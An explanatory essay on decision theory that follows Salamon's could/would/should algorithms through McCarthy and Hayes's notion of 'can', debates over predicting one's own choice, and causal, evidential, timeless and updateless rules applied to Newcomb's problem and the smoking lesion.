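# Could/Would/Should Agents: Causal Decision Theory, Its Rivals, and Systems That Do Not Weigh Alternatives

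## What a could/would/should algorithm is

A could/would/should algorithm, or CSA, is a procedure that lists possible actions, estimates the payoff each would bring, and takes the action with the highest estimate. The term belongs to decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose when it cares about results but can't be sure what they will be. Most decision theorists take such procedures for granted and argue over how to do the estimating. Writers on CSAs first ask why anyone would build a machine that compares alternatives at all, and whether a clear line separates systems that do this from those that don't.

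Anna Salamon, then a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, raised the question in 2009 on LessWrong, a forum for essays on reasoning and AI. Suppose you are building a machine named Bob to earn as much as possible for you. Should Bob have a model of the many actions it could take and the results each would bring? Salamon thought most people were too quick to say yes, including a reader of her draft who doubted that any other kind of agent could be built. Beginners in mathematics make a similar mistake when they add fractions by adding the numerators and the denominators, then demand to know why they can't, as though a nice-sounding procedure were sound until somebody refuted it. A designer who cannot say what "could" and "would" do for a machine, or how to build a circuit that computes them, may give Bob something that looks like deliberation but lacks what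 makes deliberation useful.

### The definition

On Salamon's account, a CSA needs a list of alternatives a₁, a₂, ..., aₙ, which it labels as actions it could take. It also needs an expected payoff U(aᵢ) for each alternative, which it labels as what would happen if it took that action. We can call U(aᵢ) the would-value of aᵢ. The algorithm must then find the largest would-value, and the result of this search must cause the machine to take the corresponding action.

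A program that works out the best chess move and prints it for a human player who ignores it has the list, the would-values and the search, but it fails the last requirement. It isn't a CSA with respect to chess moves, because its output doesn't lead to a move. Salamon calls the labels primitive, meaning that the algorithm starts from them and does not derive them from anything else. Eliezer Yudkowsky had already applied this idea to simple planning programs in *Possibility and Could-ness* (2008).

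An expected payoff is an average over the ways things might turn out, with each outcome weighted by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* introduces the idea through a student who is wondering whether to study for an exam. If he is going to pass, he reasons, studying is wasted effort. If he is going to fail, it is wasted effort too. So he had better not study. His mistake is to treat the chance of passing as fixed when studying would raise it. The weights have to be the probabilities of the various states of the world *if* the agent takes the action in question:

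U(a) = Σₛ P(s if a) × u(a, s)

Here s ranges over the possible states, and u(a, s) is the value of the outcome of taking action a in state s. Most of the difficulties that follow come from the word "if" in this formula.

Bob's job is to deliver a parcel across a river. The customer pays 100 if it arrives on time and 20 if it arrives late. Bob's list has three entries.

| Alternative | Chance of arriving on time | Cost | Would-value |
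|---|---|---|---|
| a₁: drive over the bridge | 70% | 10 | 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 − 10 = 66 |
| a₂: take the ferry | 90% | 40 | 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 − 40 = 52 |
| a₃: stay in the depot | none, and no payment | 0 | 0 |

The search returns a₁, and Bob drives over the bridge.

If we arbitrarily overwrite the would-values with 3, 1 and 500, the search returns a₃, and Bob sits in the depot until somebody switches it off. Bob earns nothing but is still a CSA, because the definition ties its behaviour to the would-values without specifying how those values relate to the world. Salamon herself notes that one can build a CSA around any made-up list of actions and payoffs. The list could even include "fly to the moon" with a would-value of −5, and the entry could stay there indefinitely because the search would never select it. With a would-value of 900, the search would select it and Bob would no longer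 meet the definition, because Bob has no movement that the search could trigger.

### Four puzzle pieces

If a CSA can be as useless as Bob in the depot, its structure alone cannot explain why anyone would want one. Salamon divided this problem into four parts.

CSAs are common. To a first approximation, people weigh alternatives and act on the one from which they expect most. So do some other animals, though far from all, and many programs that play games or draw up schedules. She took this as a sign that the structure is useful. Silas Barta, one of her readers, denied that people generally work this way. He argued that many human actions come too fast for the brain to have formed and compared several responses, and that even when people believe they are comparing, they often pick by gut feeling and adjust the comparison to fit afterwards. Another reader wondered whether the structure might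 have evolved only once. In that case the animals would all have inherited it from a shared ancestor, the programs would be human copies of it, and all these cases would count as a single success. These are fair objections to inferring that the structure is useful because it is common. They do less damage to the claim that CSAs exist, since a program that scores every legal move and plays the highest-scoring one is a CSA regardless of how people make decisions.

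Salamon rejects a common explanation of why CSAs are useful. Many people find their usefulness unsurprising because they picture a moment when several futures are really open, so that an agent that thinks hard can get the best of them. There is no such moment under determinism, the thesis that the laws of nature and the state of the world at one time fix everything that happens later. book excerptise's *Freedom Evolves*, a page of extracts from Daniel Dennett's book on free will, gives Peter van Inwagen's wording: "There is at any instant exactly one physically possible future." A CSA that obeys deterministic laws goes through only one sequence of physical movements, some of which observers describe as examining alternatives and others as acting.

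The machine may still be choosing. The computer scientist Gary Drescher argued this in a talk of the same year, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*. He imagines a program that simulates a small world with an agent in it. If the agent goes one way it gets some fruit, and if it goes the other way it falls off a cliff. The program fixes every event in advance, yet the agent computes what would happen if it went towards the cliff, and that computation is why it doesn't go there. For Drescher, saying that no choice takes place because the outcome was already settled is like saying that nobody adds up a column of numbers because the total was already settled. He adds that the argument still holds if the world is slightly random.

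This seems right as an account of what choosing is, but it only partly explains why choosing is useful. Drescher observes that an agent that correctly anticipates the results of its possible actions will reach its goals better than one that acts at random, or than a fatalist that sees no point in doing anything. But random and fatalistic agents are easy to outperform. Salamon wanted to know why a CSA should do better than deterministic systems built in other ways, some of which are very good at what they do.

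Her third piece concerns the would-values a chess player uses when considering a move. These are presumably not arbitrary, and have some property that the 500 for staying in the depot lacks. Salamon did not know what that property was, or how to write an algorithm to compute would-values that have it. Accuracy is the obvious candidate. We can check Bob's estimate for the bridge, at least roughly, by sending him over it on many mornings. But he does not take the ferry on this particular morning, so there is no ferry trip to compare with the figure of 52.

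If Bob's construction and circumstances determine that it will take the bridge, then the past and the laws of nature together rule out its taking the ferry. To compute the would-value of the ferry, Bob has to work out what would happen if something impossible happened. It needs a meaning for "if I take the ferry" that fits with the rest of its model of the world and does not let it derive, say, that taking the ferry would mean the laws of physics had been broken. Philosophers call such conditionals counterfactuals and have no agreed general method for evaluating them.

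### Systems that do not compare alternatives

Salamon gives rivers, thermostats and evolution as examples of what Bob might resemble if not a CSA. A river reaches the sea without representing the routes it might have taken. In an old-fashioned thermostat, a strip of metal bends as the room cools and closes a circuit, but the device never represents the colder room that would result from leaving the circuit open. Evolution has produced wings and eyes without choosing from a list of possible animals. All three bring about definite changes in the world, and Salamon saw no reason in principle why a much more capable system might not also just take useful actions, without representing coulds or woulds.

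Her outline for the series of posts adds the look-up table, a stored list that gives an action for every input, and what she calls "non-agent-like jumbles of wires". The table is the most instructive of these because it can match a CSA's every action. Suppose that Bob hears a traffic report each morning, which is either "clear" or "jammed". A policy assigns an action to each possible input, so with two reports and three actions there are 3 × 3 = 9 policies. Suppose also that the figures above hold on clear mornings, but that on jammed mornings the chance of arriving on time by the bridge drops to 20%. The bridge's would-value is then 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 20 − 10 = 26, which is below the ferry's 52. Bob's policy is therefore to take the bridge when the report is "clear" and the ferry when it is "jammed". Somebody could write this policy on a card and build a second machine that reads the card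 and always makes the same deliveries as Bob. The second machine is a non-CSA, because it has no would-values and compares nothing when it acts. The two machines differ only in how they produce their actions, so no record of their deliveries could show which one is the CSA.

Others had made nearly the same distinction before Salamon. In *Good and Real*, Drescher (2006) contrasts "situation-action" machinery with "prediction-value" machinery, which is close to what he calls a choice machine in his talk. In a description that ArtsJournal printed, a situation-action machine is like a person who carries a list of rules in a wallet, looks up the rule for each important decision, and obeys it without knowing why. A choice machine works out what each action would lead to and selects according to how much it values each result. One programmer who read Salamon's post recognised both patterns in ordinary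 life. The programmer's code sorted circumstances into branches, each with its action written in beforehand, and rarely collected possible actions to rank them. When looking for dessert, however, the programmer considered what was in the fridge, what would taste better and what was about to go off.

Dennett uses the same pair of terms but defines them differently. According to Reason's review of his book *Freedom Evolves*, amoebas, birds and most other animals are situation-action machines, with a more or less fixed repertoire from natural selection, while people are choice machines because they generate their own reasons for acting. This is a stricter requirement than Salamon's. To be a CSA, a chess program needs only a list of moves, numbers scoring them and a search that selects one; it doesn't need reasons of its own. Her definition therefore groups some very simple machines with people.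 Barta thought it included everything, even a pebble, an argument that needs a full treatment of its own.

### Newcomb's problem and the varieties of CSA

There is a second contrast, which is easily confused with the one between CSAs and everything else. Two machines may both compare alternatives and still disagree about how to compute a would-value. The standard case is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. Earlier, a reliable predictor forecast the choice and filled the opaque box accordingly, with the million if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and with nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both. (In Drescher's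 telling the predictor records the local state of the universe in great detail and runs a simulation faster than real time.) The agent knows all this, and the contents of the boxes can no longer change. The payoffs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets them out, are these:

| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
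| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one. But agents who take one box nearly always leave with $1,000,000, while agents who take both nearly always leave with $1,000.

All sides in the dispute over this problem agree that the agent should compare two alternatives and take the better one. They disagree about P(s if a), the probability of each forecast *if* the agent takes one box or both. Causal decision theory (CDT) values an action by what it would cause. Evidential decision theory (EDT) values it by the payoff one would expect on learning that the agent had taken it. Timeless decision theory (TDT) treats the agent as choosing the output of its own algorithm. Updateless decision theory (UDT) follows the policy that looks best before any observation comes in, so the alternatives on its list are whole policies rather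 than single actions. Each rule fills in the would-values differently, but an agent following any of them is a CSA, since the C stands for "could" rather than "causal".

A look-up table, by contrast, falls outside this dispute because it has no would-values. A machine following a card that reads "if offered these two boxes, take the opaque one" would still earn a million dollars from a reliable predictor. An observer who sees a machine take one box therefore can't tell from that whether it is a CSA, let alone which kind.

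Salamon came to CSAs through Newcomb's problem, which she and Steve Rayhawk had tried to solve at Yudkowsky's request. She concluded that people who disagree about the problem disagree about which counterfactuals should underlie the word "should". Her terminology changed as she wrote. CSA stands for "Could/Should Agent" in the outline, "Could/Would/Should Agent" in her comment under the next post, and "Could/Would/Should Algorithm" in the post with the full definition. The last fits best, since the definition describes a procedure and doesn't specify the body that carries it out. A reader later remarked that she wrote only three posts of the planned series, which is correct if the outline is excluded from the four listed on the series page, *Decision Theory*. At the end of the third numbered post, she promises to consider when each type of CSA is useful, but that part of her answer exists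 only as a sketch in the outline.

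## Where the list of possible actions comes from

A CSA starts from a list of actions it labels as ones it could take, and Salamon's definition leaves open how an action gets onto the list. If Bob is deterministic, only one of the three actions on Bob's list will happen on a given morning. Either the labels on the other two are false, or "could" means something other than "might really happen". Yudkowsky took the second view in *Possibility and Could-ness*, which starts from what simple planning programs do.

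### Reachability

A planner receives a starting state, a goal and a set of actions, each of which turns one state into another. It searches for a series of actions that leads from the start to the goal. One search method is forward chaining. The planner adds to a collection of states it has found a way to reach, and stops when the collection includes the goal.

Suppose Bob's map shows a road from the depot north to the bridge and another south to the ferry landing. The bridge and the ferry both lead to a market square across the river, and the customer lives one street beyond the square. There is also a lighthouse on an island that no road or boat reaches.

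| Round | Places that gain the label "reachable" | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | depot | Bob is there |
| 1 | bridge, ferry landing | one drive from the depot |
| 2 | market square | across from the bridge or the landing |
| 3 | customer's house | one street from the square |

The planner can now read off a route that goes north, over the bridge and down the street, although Bob has not moved yet. It never gives the lighthouse that label.

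The label passes from each place to the next, starting with Bob's own moves. The planner assumes that Bob can make each move, such as driving north, without working out whether he can, because otherwise it would have no routes to search. Yudkowsky therefore calls actions primitively reachable. A CSA likewise supposes each output on its list in turn and extrapolates from there.

Planners also benefit from a label for states they have ruled out, such as a car that runs on a perpetual motion machine. Yudkowsky thinks that people's brains use both labels and that people mistake these labels for features of the world. When people hear that determinism permits only one future, they label every action but one as impossible, which seems to contradict their feeling that they could do any of them.

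But the two labels mean different things. "I could jump off this cliff" means that jumping is among the actions my planning starts from. "It is physically impossible that I will jump" means that my decision procedure, given its preferences, never returns "jump". Both are true of someone who doesn't want to die. Similarly, Bob could take the ferry on a clear morning, although the laws of physics and its construction guarantee that it won't. If the customer paid 200 for punctuality instead of 100, the ferry's would-value would be 142 against the bridge's 136, and the same procedure would return the ferry, but no payment would get Bob to the lighthouse.

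Yudkowsky's full phrase is "I could reach state X by taking action Y, if I wanted". He warns against confusing this "could" with the one in "I could have a heart attack at any time", which means that the event has some probability, not that I can do it whenever I like.

He goes too far when he writes that nobody can build a decision algorithm that directly outputs the only action it can possibly output. The machine that reads Bob's policy off a card does almost exactly that. He needs only the narrower claim that somebody has to compare the actions at some point to discover which one belongs on the card.

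### Replacing a part's outputs with free inputs

Nearly forty years earlier, the computer scientists McCarthy and Hayes (1969) wanted a program that could show that it had alternatives without denying that it was a deterministic machine. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, they represent the world as a system of automata, simple machines that send one another signals at each tick of a clock. An automaton's current state and the signals it receives determine its next state. To find out what one part p can do, they replace its outputs with inputs that can be set freely. If some sequence of these inputs would eventually bring the system into a state that satisfies a condition π, then p can bring about π in the starting situation s, written can(p, π, s).

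Their example has three parts, all starting in state 0. The state of part 2 changes by the rule

a₂(t+1) = a₂(t) + s₁(t) + 2s₃(t)

where s₁ and s₃ are the signals from parts 1 and 3. Part 1 sends a 2 at the first tick and a 1 at every later tick. Part 3 only ever sends 0. So part 2 runs through 0, 2, 3, 4 and so on, and is never in state 1. Now cut the line from part 1 and set its first signal to 1 by hand. Part 2 moves to 0 + 1 + 0 = 1, which means that part 1 can put part 2 in state 1 although it never will. If we restore that line and cut the one from part 3, part 1 still sends its opening 2. Part 2 jumps to at least 2 and, since no signal in the example is negative, never comes down. Part 3 cannot put it in state 1.

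This gives "can" an exact meaning in a world where only one thing ever happens. Causal decision theory uses the same surgery and calls it an intervention. McCarthy and Hayes held that a reasoning machine should use roughly this notion internally, because it has not yet computed what it will do. But part 1 in the example is a counter attached to a wire and does not reason. The test establishes which labels would be true of a part, even if the part contains none.

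What a person can do also depends on where we make the cut. If we cut at the joints, a person can jump over a building, because some sequence of joint movements would do it. If we cut where nerve signals reach the muscles, the person cannot jump over the building, but anybody can ride a unicycle, because the right signals would do it. If we cut at an imagined organ of will that sends decisions to the rest of the brain, the person cannot dial the President's secret number, because they don't know it. We could keep narrowing the notion until people can do only what they actually do, but then the word "can" would be superfluous. McCarthy and Hayes declined to pick a single best place to cut, and thought that each notion has its uses.

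If the agent receives outside signals, we can define what it can achieve in two ways. We can require one fixed sequence of outputs that works whatever signals arrive, or we can let the outputs depend on the signals. Suppose the goal is for Bob to be on the better route, and the traffic report could say either "clear" or "jammed". On the first reading Bob cannot bring this about, because no single drive guarantees it. On the second reading Bob can, because a machine in Bob's place that took the bridge on "clear" and the ferry on "jammed" would succeed every time. McCarthy and Hayes did not know which reading was preferable. For a CSA, this is the choice between a list of actions and a list of policies.

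McCarthy and Hayes also saw that "can" depends on how we divide the world into parts. A Martian might treat all the heads in a room as one part and all the bodies as another, and would then get different answers about what each part can do. McCarthy and Hayes reply that a head interacts more closely with its own body than with other heads. They add a counting argument that few automata split into two loosely connected parts at all, so one that splits in two quite different ways must be very rare. They conclude that our usual division of the world is, with overwhelming probability, the uniquely preferred one. The argument seems too weak to support that conclusion, because they never worked out the count and it ranges over all possible automata. Even without the argument, it is plausible that some divisions are better than others for reasons that don't depend on taste.

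### Listing and selecting

Much later, McCarthy (2005), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, split choice into two stages. The first computes the possible actions and their consequences, and the second selects the action with the best consequences and does it. Write Result(a, s) for the situation that follows from doing a in situation s. With two actions, the second stage is

Choose(a₁, a₂, s) = a₁ if the agent prefers Result(a₁, s) to Result(a₂, s), and a₂ otherwise

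A theory of Result alone specifies what each action leads to but not which action occurs, so it branches. Adding the rule that the chosen action occurs leaves a single line of events. In McCarthy's example, greedy John will have $2 million if he does A₁ and $1 million if he does A₂, and he always prefers more wealth, so he does A₁. The A₂ branch is still needed because applying the rule requires comparing the two outcomes.

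McCarthy treats Result(a, s) as an approximate situation, not a complete state of the world. This partly answers Salamon's worry about impossible actions, because John can consider having $1 million without working out how his brain would have had to differ for him to settle for it.

The theory is less detailed about the first stage. The formulas take A₁ and A₂ as given, and McCarthy omits, for simplicity, the axioms stating that these are exactly the actions available. He does describe how people often shorten the list by discarding actions with obviously bad consequences before comparing the rest. When somebody mentions a discarded action, they say "Oh, I could do that, but I really can't". The "could" refers to the longer list and the "can't" to the shorter one.

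Like Salamon, McCarthy excluded look-up tables, however they behaved. He still hoped that experiments could show whether animals compare consequences. In his example, an ape moves a lever left or right to release a prize, which bounces off six baffles towards the ape or a rival. The baffles have 64 possible settings. If training on 32 of them enabled the ape to handle the other 32, McCarthy would conclude that it could foresee the bounces. But the ape might instead have found a short rule linking baffle settings to lever positions. McCarthy added the extra baffles to exclude this possibility, but they only make it less likely.

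### Predicting one's own choice

One reader of Salamon's post thought that her puzzle about impossible actions rested on a mistake. The reader argued that Bob isn't reasoning counterfactually when it works out what would happen if it took the ferry, because it doesn't yet know that it won't take the ferry. Another reader added that there is no fact, and so no counterfactual, until the decision process finishes.

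This explains why an agent can usually consider several actions without contradicting itself, but not how it should compute the would-values. Not knowing whether something will happen is also the wrong test for putting it on the list. Bob doesn't know whether there will be a traffic jam, but a jam isn't one of its alternatives. And after a year of clear mornings, Bob might be quite sure that it will take the bridge and still run the comparison. Yudkowsky corrected the first reader on this point, saying that the agent needs to be uncertain about which action is best, not about which one it will take. An agent that did whatever it predicted it would do would have no more guidance than a calculator following the rule "print whatever I am going to print for 2 + 2," which any number would satisfy.

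Philosophers disagree about whether a deliberating agent should predict its own choice at all. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, defends two theses. The weak thesis is that an agent must regard each of its options as a serious possibility. The strong thesis, which Wolfgang Spohn had argued for in 1977, is that the agent must not assign any probability to taking them, not even an intermediate one such as 70%.

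In Levi's argument, somebody offers Bob a bet that pays 10 if he takes the bridge, and Bob decides about the bet and the route together. At a price of 9, taking the bet and the bridge is worth 66 + 10 − 9 = 67, which beats every other combination. That combination is best at any price below 10, so the fair price is 10, and Bob's betting rate on the bridge is 10/10, or 1. If betting rates measure belief, Bob is certain that he will take the bridge. The weak thesis then implies that the ferry was never an option. The same reasoning would eliminate every inferior option in every decision, leaving rules for choosing well with nothing to exclude.

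Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, traces part of the case to the fact that an agent's willingness to bet on its own act depends on the net gain, not the odds. For example, if Bob is offered a bet that costs 80 and pays 100 if it takes the ferry, it accepts and takes the ferry, since 52 + 20 = 72 is more than 66. Offered the same odds at a tenth of the size, it refuses, since 52 + 2 = 54 is less. Bob's bets therefore don't give a single number for its confidence that it will take the ferry. It seems safer to conclude that bets measure confidence poorly when the bettor controls the result than that Bob has no such confidence.

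Levi's claim is more careful than his title. He says that the argument works only if fair betting rates and probabilities coincide, and that otherwise probabilities for one's own options are a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation. He does not say that such probabilities are incoherent. Rabinowicz objected that an agent willing to take a bet together with an act may not be willing to take the bet by itself. Levi replied that an agent who considers the bet by itself has stopped deliberating about the act.

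Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rejects the thesis that people cannot assign probabilities to their own actions while deliberating, and suggests several uses for these probabilities. He argues that if the thesis were true, the probabilities would vanish whenever somebody began to deliberate and reappear at the end, and neither change would follow the standard rule for revising beliefs on evidence. The thesis would also rule out probabilities for other events that depend on the choice. A man choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, who knows that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, could have no view on how likely she is to worry. It would also be odd if onlookers could estimate what he will do but he could not, since he has the best evidence about his own intentions.

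Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, answer that such gaps are ordinary. In their example, a detective is 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she finds new evidence, and she spends the afternoon thinking it over. During that time it would be misleading to report her confidence as 75%, but she has no new figure yet. The old figure may survive as a record, and Liu and Price think much of the dispute is about whether to call that record a belief.

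A CSA can mostly avoid assigning probabilities to its own actions, because the formula for U(a) uses the probability of each state if the agent does a, not the probability that it will do a. The exception is a CSA that computes conditional probabilities by the usual ratio, P(s and a) divided by P(a). It has to assign its actions some probability, and if it becomes certain that it won't take the ferry, it will have to divide by zero to evaluate that option.

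A choice can also be unpredictable for physical reasons. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red light and a green one. If the box is given the prediction that it will flash green, it flashes red, and vice versa. Such a box is deterministic and easy to build. But if a predictor who knows the whole past has to reveal its prediction to the box, determinism seems to guarantee that the prediction is right, even though the box is wired to make it wrong.

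Ismael first denies that determinism makes such a predictor possible. Deriving the future from the laws requires the total state of the world, and nobody inside the world can establish that they have observed everything in it. In Newtonian physics, for example, one more body could always alter the forces. Her second point, which matters more for deliberation, is that the prediction is itself one of the causes of what the box does. A predictor may be right about the box every time if it keeps its predictions to itself, but it will fail once it has to announce them.

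A deliberating agent is like the predictor who has to announce its forecast, because any forecast the agent makes of its own choice is available to the process that chooses. Ismael observes that this can also help the agent. If someone asks a machine "What answer are you about to display?", whatever it displays will be true, so it can display the answer whose effects it prefers. She regards decisions as self-fulfilling predictions of this kind. The agent then uses them to form its other expectations, which should allow for the chance that it won't do what it decided. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) proposes a similarly modest claim, that a free agent's acts are not *always* predictable, even when the agent doesn't randomise and the predictor has full information about it.

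Resistance to prediction is not a sign that a system is a CSA, because the box with the two lights resists prediction and is just a look-up table with two entries.

### How the list describes an action

Even when the right actions are on the list, a CSA can go wrong because of how the list describes them. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, imagines that you find a bush whose berries might be blueberries or poisonous tutsan berries. They are blueberries, so eating one would be eating a blueberry, but "eat a blueberry" must not be on your list. Suppose you put the chance of tutsan at 60%, and a blueberry is worth 10 to you, a tutsan berry −100 and walking on 0. The entry "eat a berry from this bush" has a would-value of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−100) = −56, so you walk on. If the list also includes "eat a blueberry", that entry has a would-value of 10, because a blueberry cannot be tutsan. The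 search returns it, and you eat something you think is probably poisonous. Schwarz shows that the error arises under both causal and evidential decision theory.

More ordinary descriptions cause the same problem. "Raise my arms" entails that I am not paralysed, so if I dread paralysis, the entry gains value merely by ruling it out. "Drive over the bridge" entails that the bridge is still standing. If Bob thinks a flood may have washed it away overnight, the entry should be "take the north road" instead. Descriptions can also be too vague. For example, "eat something" doesn't distinguish the berry from the cracker in your bag.

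Schwarz sets out three conditions on an agent's options. The agent must be able to make each option true, every act within its power must have an option that leads to it, and no option may entail another. By "able" he means, roughly, that some variation in the agent's beliefs and desires would lead to a decision that makes the option true. This definition is close to Yudkowsky's "if I wanted", and Schwarz admits that it is vague in some cases. If you have a severe phobia of spiders, for example, it isn't clear that wanting to touch one counts as a variation of *your* desires.

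The conditions are hard to meet with ordinary descriptions. An experienced marksman controls his posture so finely that he is in effect choosing among thousands of combinations of forces in his joints. Descriptions that distinguished all these combinations would have to be very specific, and he could not be sure that any such description was true of him. Treating his options as decisions to shoot, rather than as bodily movements, doesn't help, because "decide to shoot at the target" fits thousands of the combinations equally well.

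Schwarz's solution comes from robotics. A robot's decision module sends a motor command L, and the robot's probabilities include a tag L* that stands for the command without describing it. The robot represents what it knows about L as probabilities given L*, such as an 80% chance of moving left and a 20% chance of staying put. It can learn these probabilities by watching what happens after it sends the command, and news of a slippery floor may change them to 50% each. Schwarz proposes that we model all rational choosers this way. The model still doesn't fit some cases, such as one where a demon will strike you down whenever you are about to decide to turn left. You have the tag for turning left but cannot make the decision. Schwarz is inclined to restrict decision theory to agents with full control over their decisions.

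### What a definition must say about the list

The tags serve the same purpose as Yudkowsky's primitive actions and McCarthy and Hayes's free inputs. All three start from a system's outputs and leave the system to calculate their effects. A precise definition of a CSA should likewise say what counts as an output, which for Bob might be the commands to its motor. It should require each entry on the list to stand for one output or, if the entries are policies, for one mapping from inputs to outputs. An output's effects belong in the would-value. Bob's list then excludes "Fly to the moon", whatever its would-value, because no command of Bob's corresponds to it.

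The definition should not require a complete list. Bob considers only three of the thousands of moves its wheels allow, and a program that discards most moves early still compares the rest. The list needs at least two entries, because with only one the search would have nothing to reject. The definition also need not specify whether the system predicts its own choice, provided that the would-values, not the prediction, produce the act.

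However, the definition must require the machine itself to contain the list. By McCarthy and Hayes's test, there is something part 1 could do, even though part 1 has no list. An observer with a good enough diagram could run the same test on a thermostat. In a planning program, we can point to the list because a programmer wrote it. For a brain, or a machine that nobody designed line by line, the definition has to specify which physical facts would count as containing a list.

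## Causal, evidential, timeless and updateless ways to value an action

Even with a good list of actions, a CSA still has to put a number on each entry. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write the formula that the main decision theories share as

U(a) = Σₒ P(a ↪ o) × u(o)

Here o ranges over the possible outcomes, u(o) is the value of o, and P(a ↪ o) is the probability of o in the scenario the agent imagines when it supposes it does a. The hooked arrow stands for the troublesome "if" in the earlier formula, and its meaning differs from theory to theory.

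The reading makes no difference for Bob's deliveries. Taking a certain route is correlated with arriving on time because the route causes it, and the theories agree whenever everything correlated with an action is an effect of that action. They disagree when something is correlated with the action without being its effect, usually because somebody has predicted what the agent will do.

### Setting a variable by hand

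The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave one exact meaning to "if". His causal graphs have a node for each variable and arrows from causes to effects. The probabilities for each node depend only on the nodes with arrows leading into it. In Salamon's example, the season affects whether it is sunny at the beach, and the sunshine and the day of the week affect how many people come. To work out how many would have come last Wednesday if it had been sunny, we keep the day as Wednesday, set the weather to "sunny" regardless of the season, and compute the size of the crowd.

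We can ignore the season because an intervention cuts a variable's links to its own causes. Suppose half of all days fall in summer and half in winter, with sun on 80% of summer days and 20% of winter days. If you learn that a day was sunny, your probability that it was in summer should rise from 50% to 80%. If you learn that someone made it sunny by controlling the clouds, that probability should stay at 50%. Pearl marks the difference with an operator called "do", so that P(summer given sunny) is 80% but P(summer given do(sunny)) is 50%.

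*Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* applies the method to an example before attacking the theory. A fortune-teller reliably reads people's destinies from their palms. Yours is equally likely to be good, which is worth $100, or bad, which is worth $10. For $10, a surgeon will alter your palm so that it gives a good reading. Setting "surgery" to yes or no doesn't change your destiny, so the would-value is 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 0 = 45 with surgery and 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 = 55 without it. Someone who pays for the surgery because people with good readings do well is mistaking a sign of a good destiny for its cause.

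### Which node stands for the choice

Pearl's method doesn't settle which node in the graph should represent the agent's choice. Salamon considered three candidates.

The obvious one is the action itself. Salamon called agents that use it "Actions CSAs" and took them to be causal decision theorists. Writing A for the action node, their rule is

CDT: U(a) = Σₒ P(o given do(A = a)) × u(o)

Everything causally upstream of the action stays the same, including any prediction of it. Philosophers had versions of CDT before Pearl's graphs. In David Lewis's 1981 version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the agent averages an act's utility over hypotheses K about how the things it cares about depend on its act: U(a) = Σ P(K) × u(K and a). The versions lead to the same choices in ordinary cases and in Newcomb's problem.

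An "Innards CSA" instead sets the physical circuitry that lies between its senses and its movements. If C is that circuitry and cₐ is a state of it that would produce action a, the rule is

Innards: U(a) = Σₒ P(o given do(C = cₐ)) × u(o)

A predictor who has scanned the circuitry is now downstream of the choice, so its prediction changes when the agent imagines choosing differently.

Salamon's last candidate comes from Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory. The node is the output F of an abstract computation that the agent carries out:

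TDT: U(a) = Σₒ P(o given do(F = a)) × u(o)

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work, both display 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. A TDT agent likewise treats its decision as the result of a computation. When it imagines deciding differently, it also imagines that everything else running the same computation acts differently, and that anyone who predicts it accurately makes a different forecast.

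Her list leaves out evidential decision theory, which uses no intervention:

EDT: U(a) = Σₒ P(o given a) × u(o)

An agent using evidential decision theory (EDT) values each action by how good it would be to learn that the agent had taken it. This requires knowing how actions and outcomes are correlated, but not which actions cause which outcomes. Updateless decision theory is also missing, and it needs both a different set of alternatives and a different way of calculating their value.

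### Newcomb's problem with numbers

Suppose that the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes. For an EDT agent, taking one box is evidence that the opaque box is full:

U(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

U(both boxes) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

It takes one box. A CDT agent starts with some probability p that the opaque box is full, and setting its action by hand leaves p alone:

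U(one box) = 1,000,000p

U(both boxes) = 1,001,000p + 1,000(1 − p) = 1,000,000p + 1,000

Taking both is better by $1,000 whatever p is. The 99% never enters the comparison.

An Innards CSA and a TDT agent get the same figures as the EDT agent, 990,000 and 11,000, but they do so by supposing a change in something the predictor's forecast depends on, which would also change the contents of the box.

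To separate EDT from these two, we need a correlation that involves no predictor. The standard example is the smoking lesion, an imaginary condition of the arteries that makes people love smoking and also tends to give them cancer. Smoking itself is harmless. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, smoking is worth 1,000 to the agent and escaping cancer is worth 1,000,000. People with the lesion get cancer 99% of the time, and people without it 1% of the time. Suppose 90% of smokers have the lesion but only 10% of non-smokers do. The chance of escaping cancer is then 10.8% given smoking and 89.2% given not smoking. An EDT agent therefore abstains, because it values smoking at 109,000 and abstaining at 892,000. A CDT agent smokes, because smoking adds 1,000 and doesn't affect the lesion. The Innards CSA and the TDT agent also smoke, because neither the circuitry nor the computation causes the lesion.

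Defenders of EDT have an answer that goes back to the philosopher Ellery Eells. An agent that notices its own craving already has the bad news about its arteries and learns nothing more about them by smoking. An EDT agent with enough self-knowledge therefore smokes. But Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this version of EDT also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, whereas many people are attracted to EDT because it takes only one.

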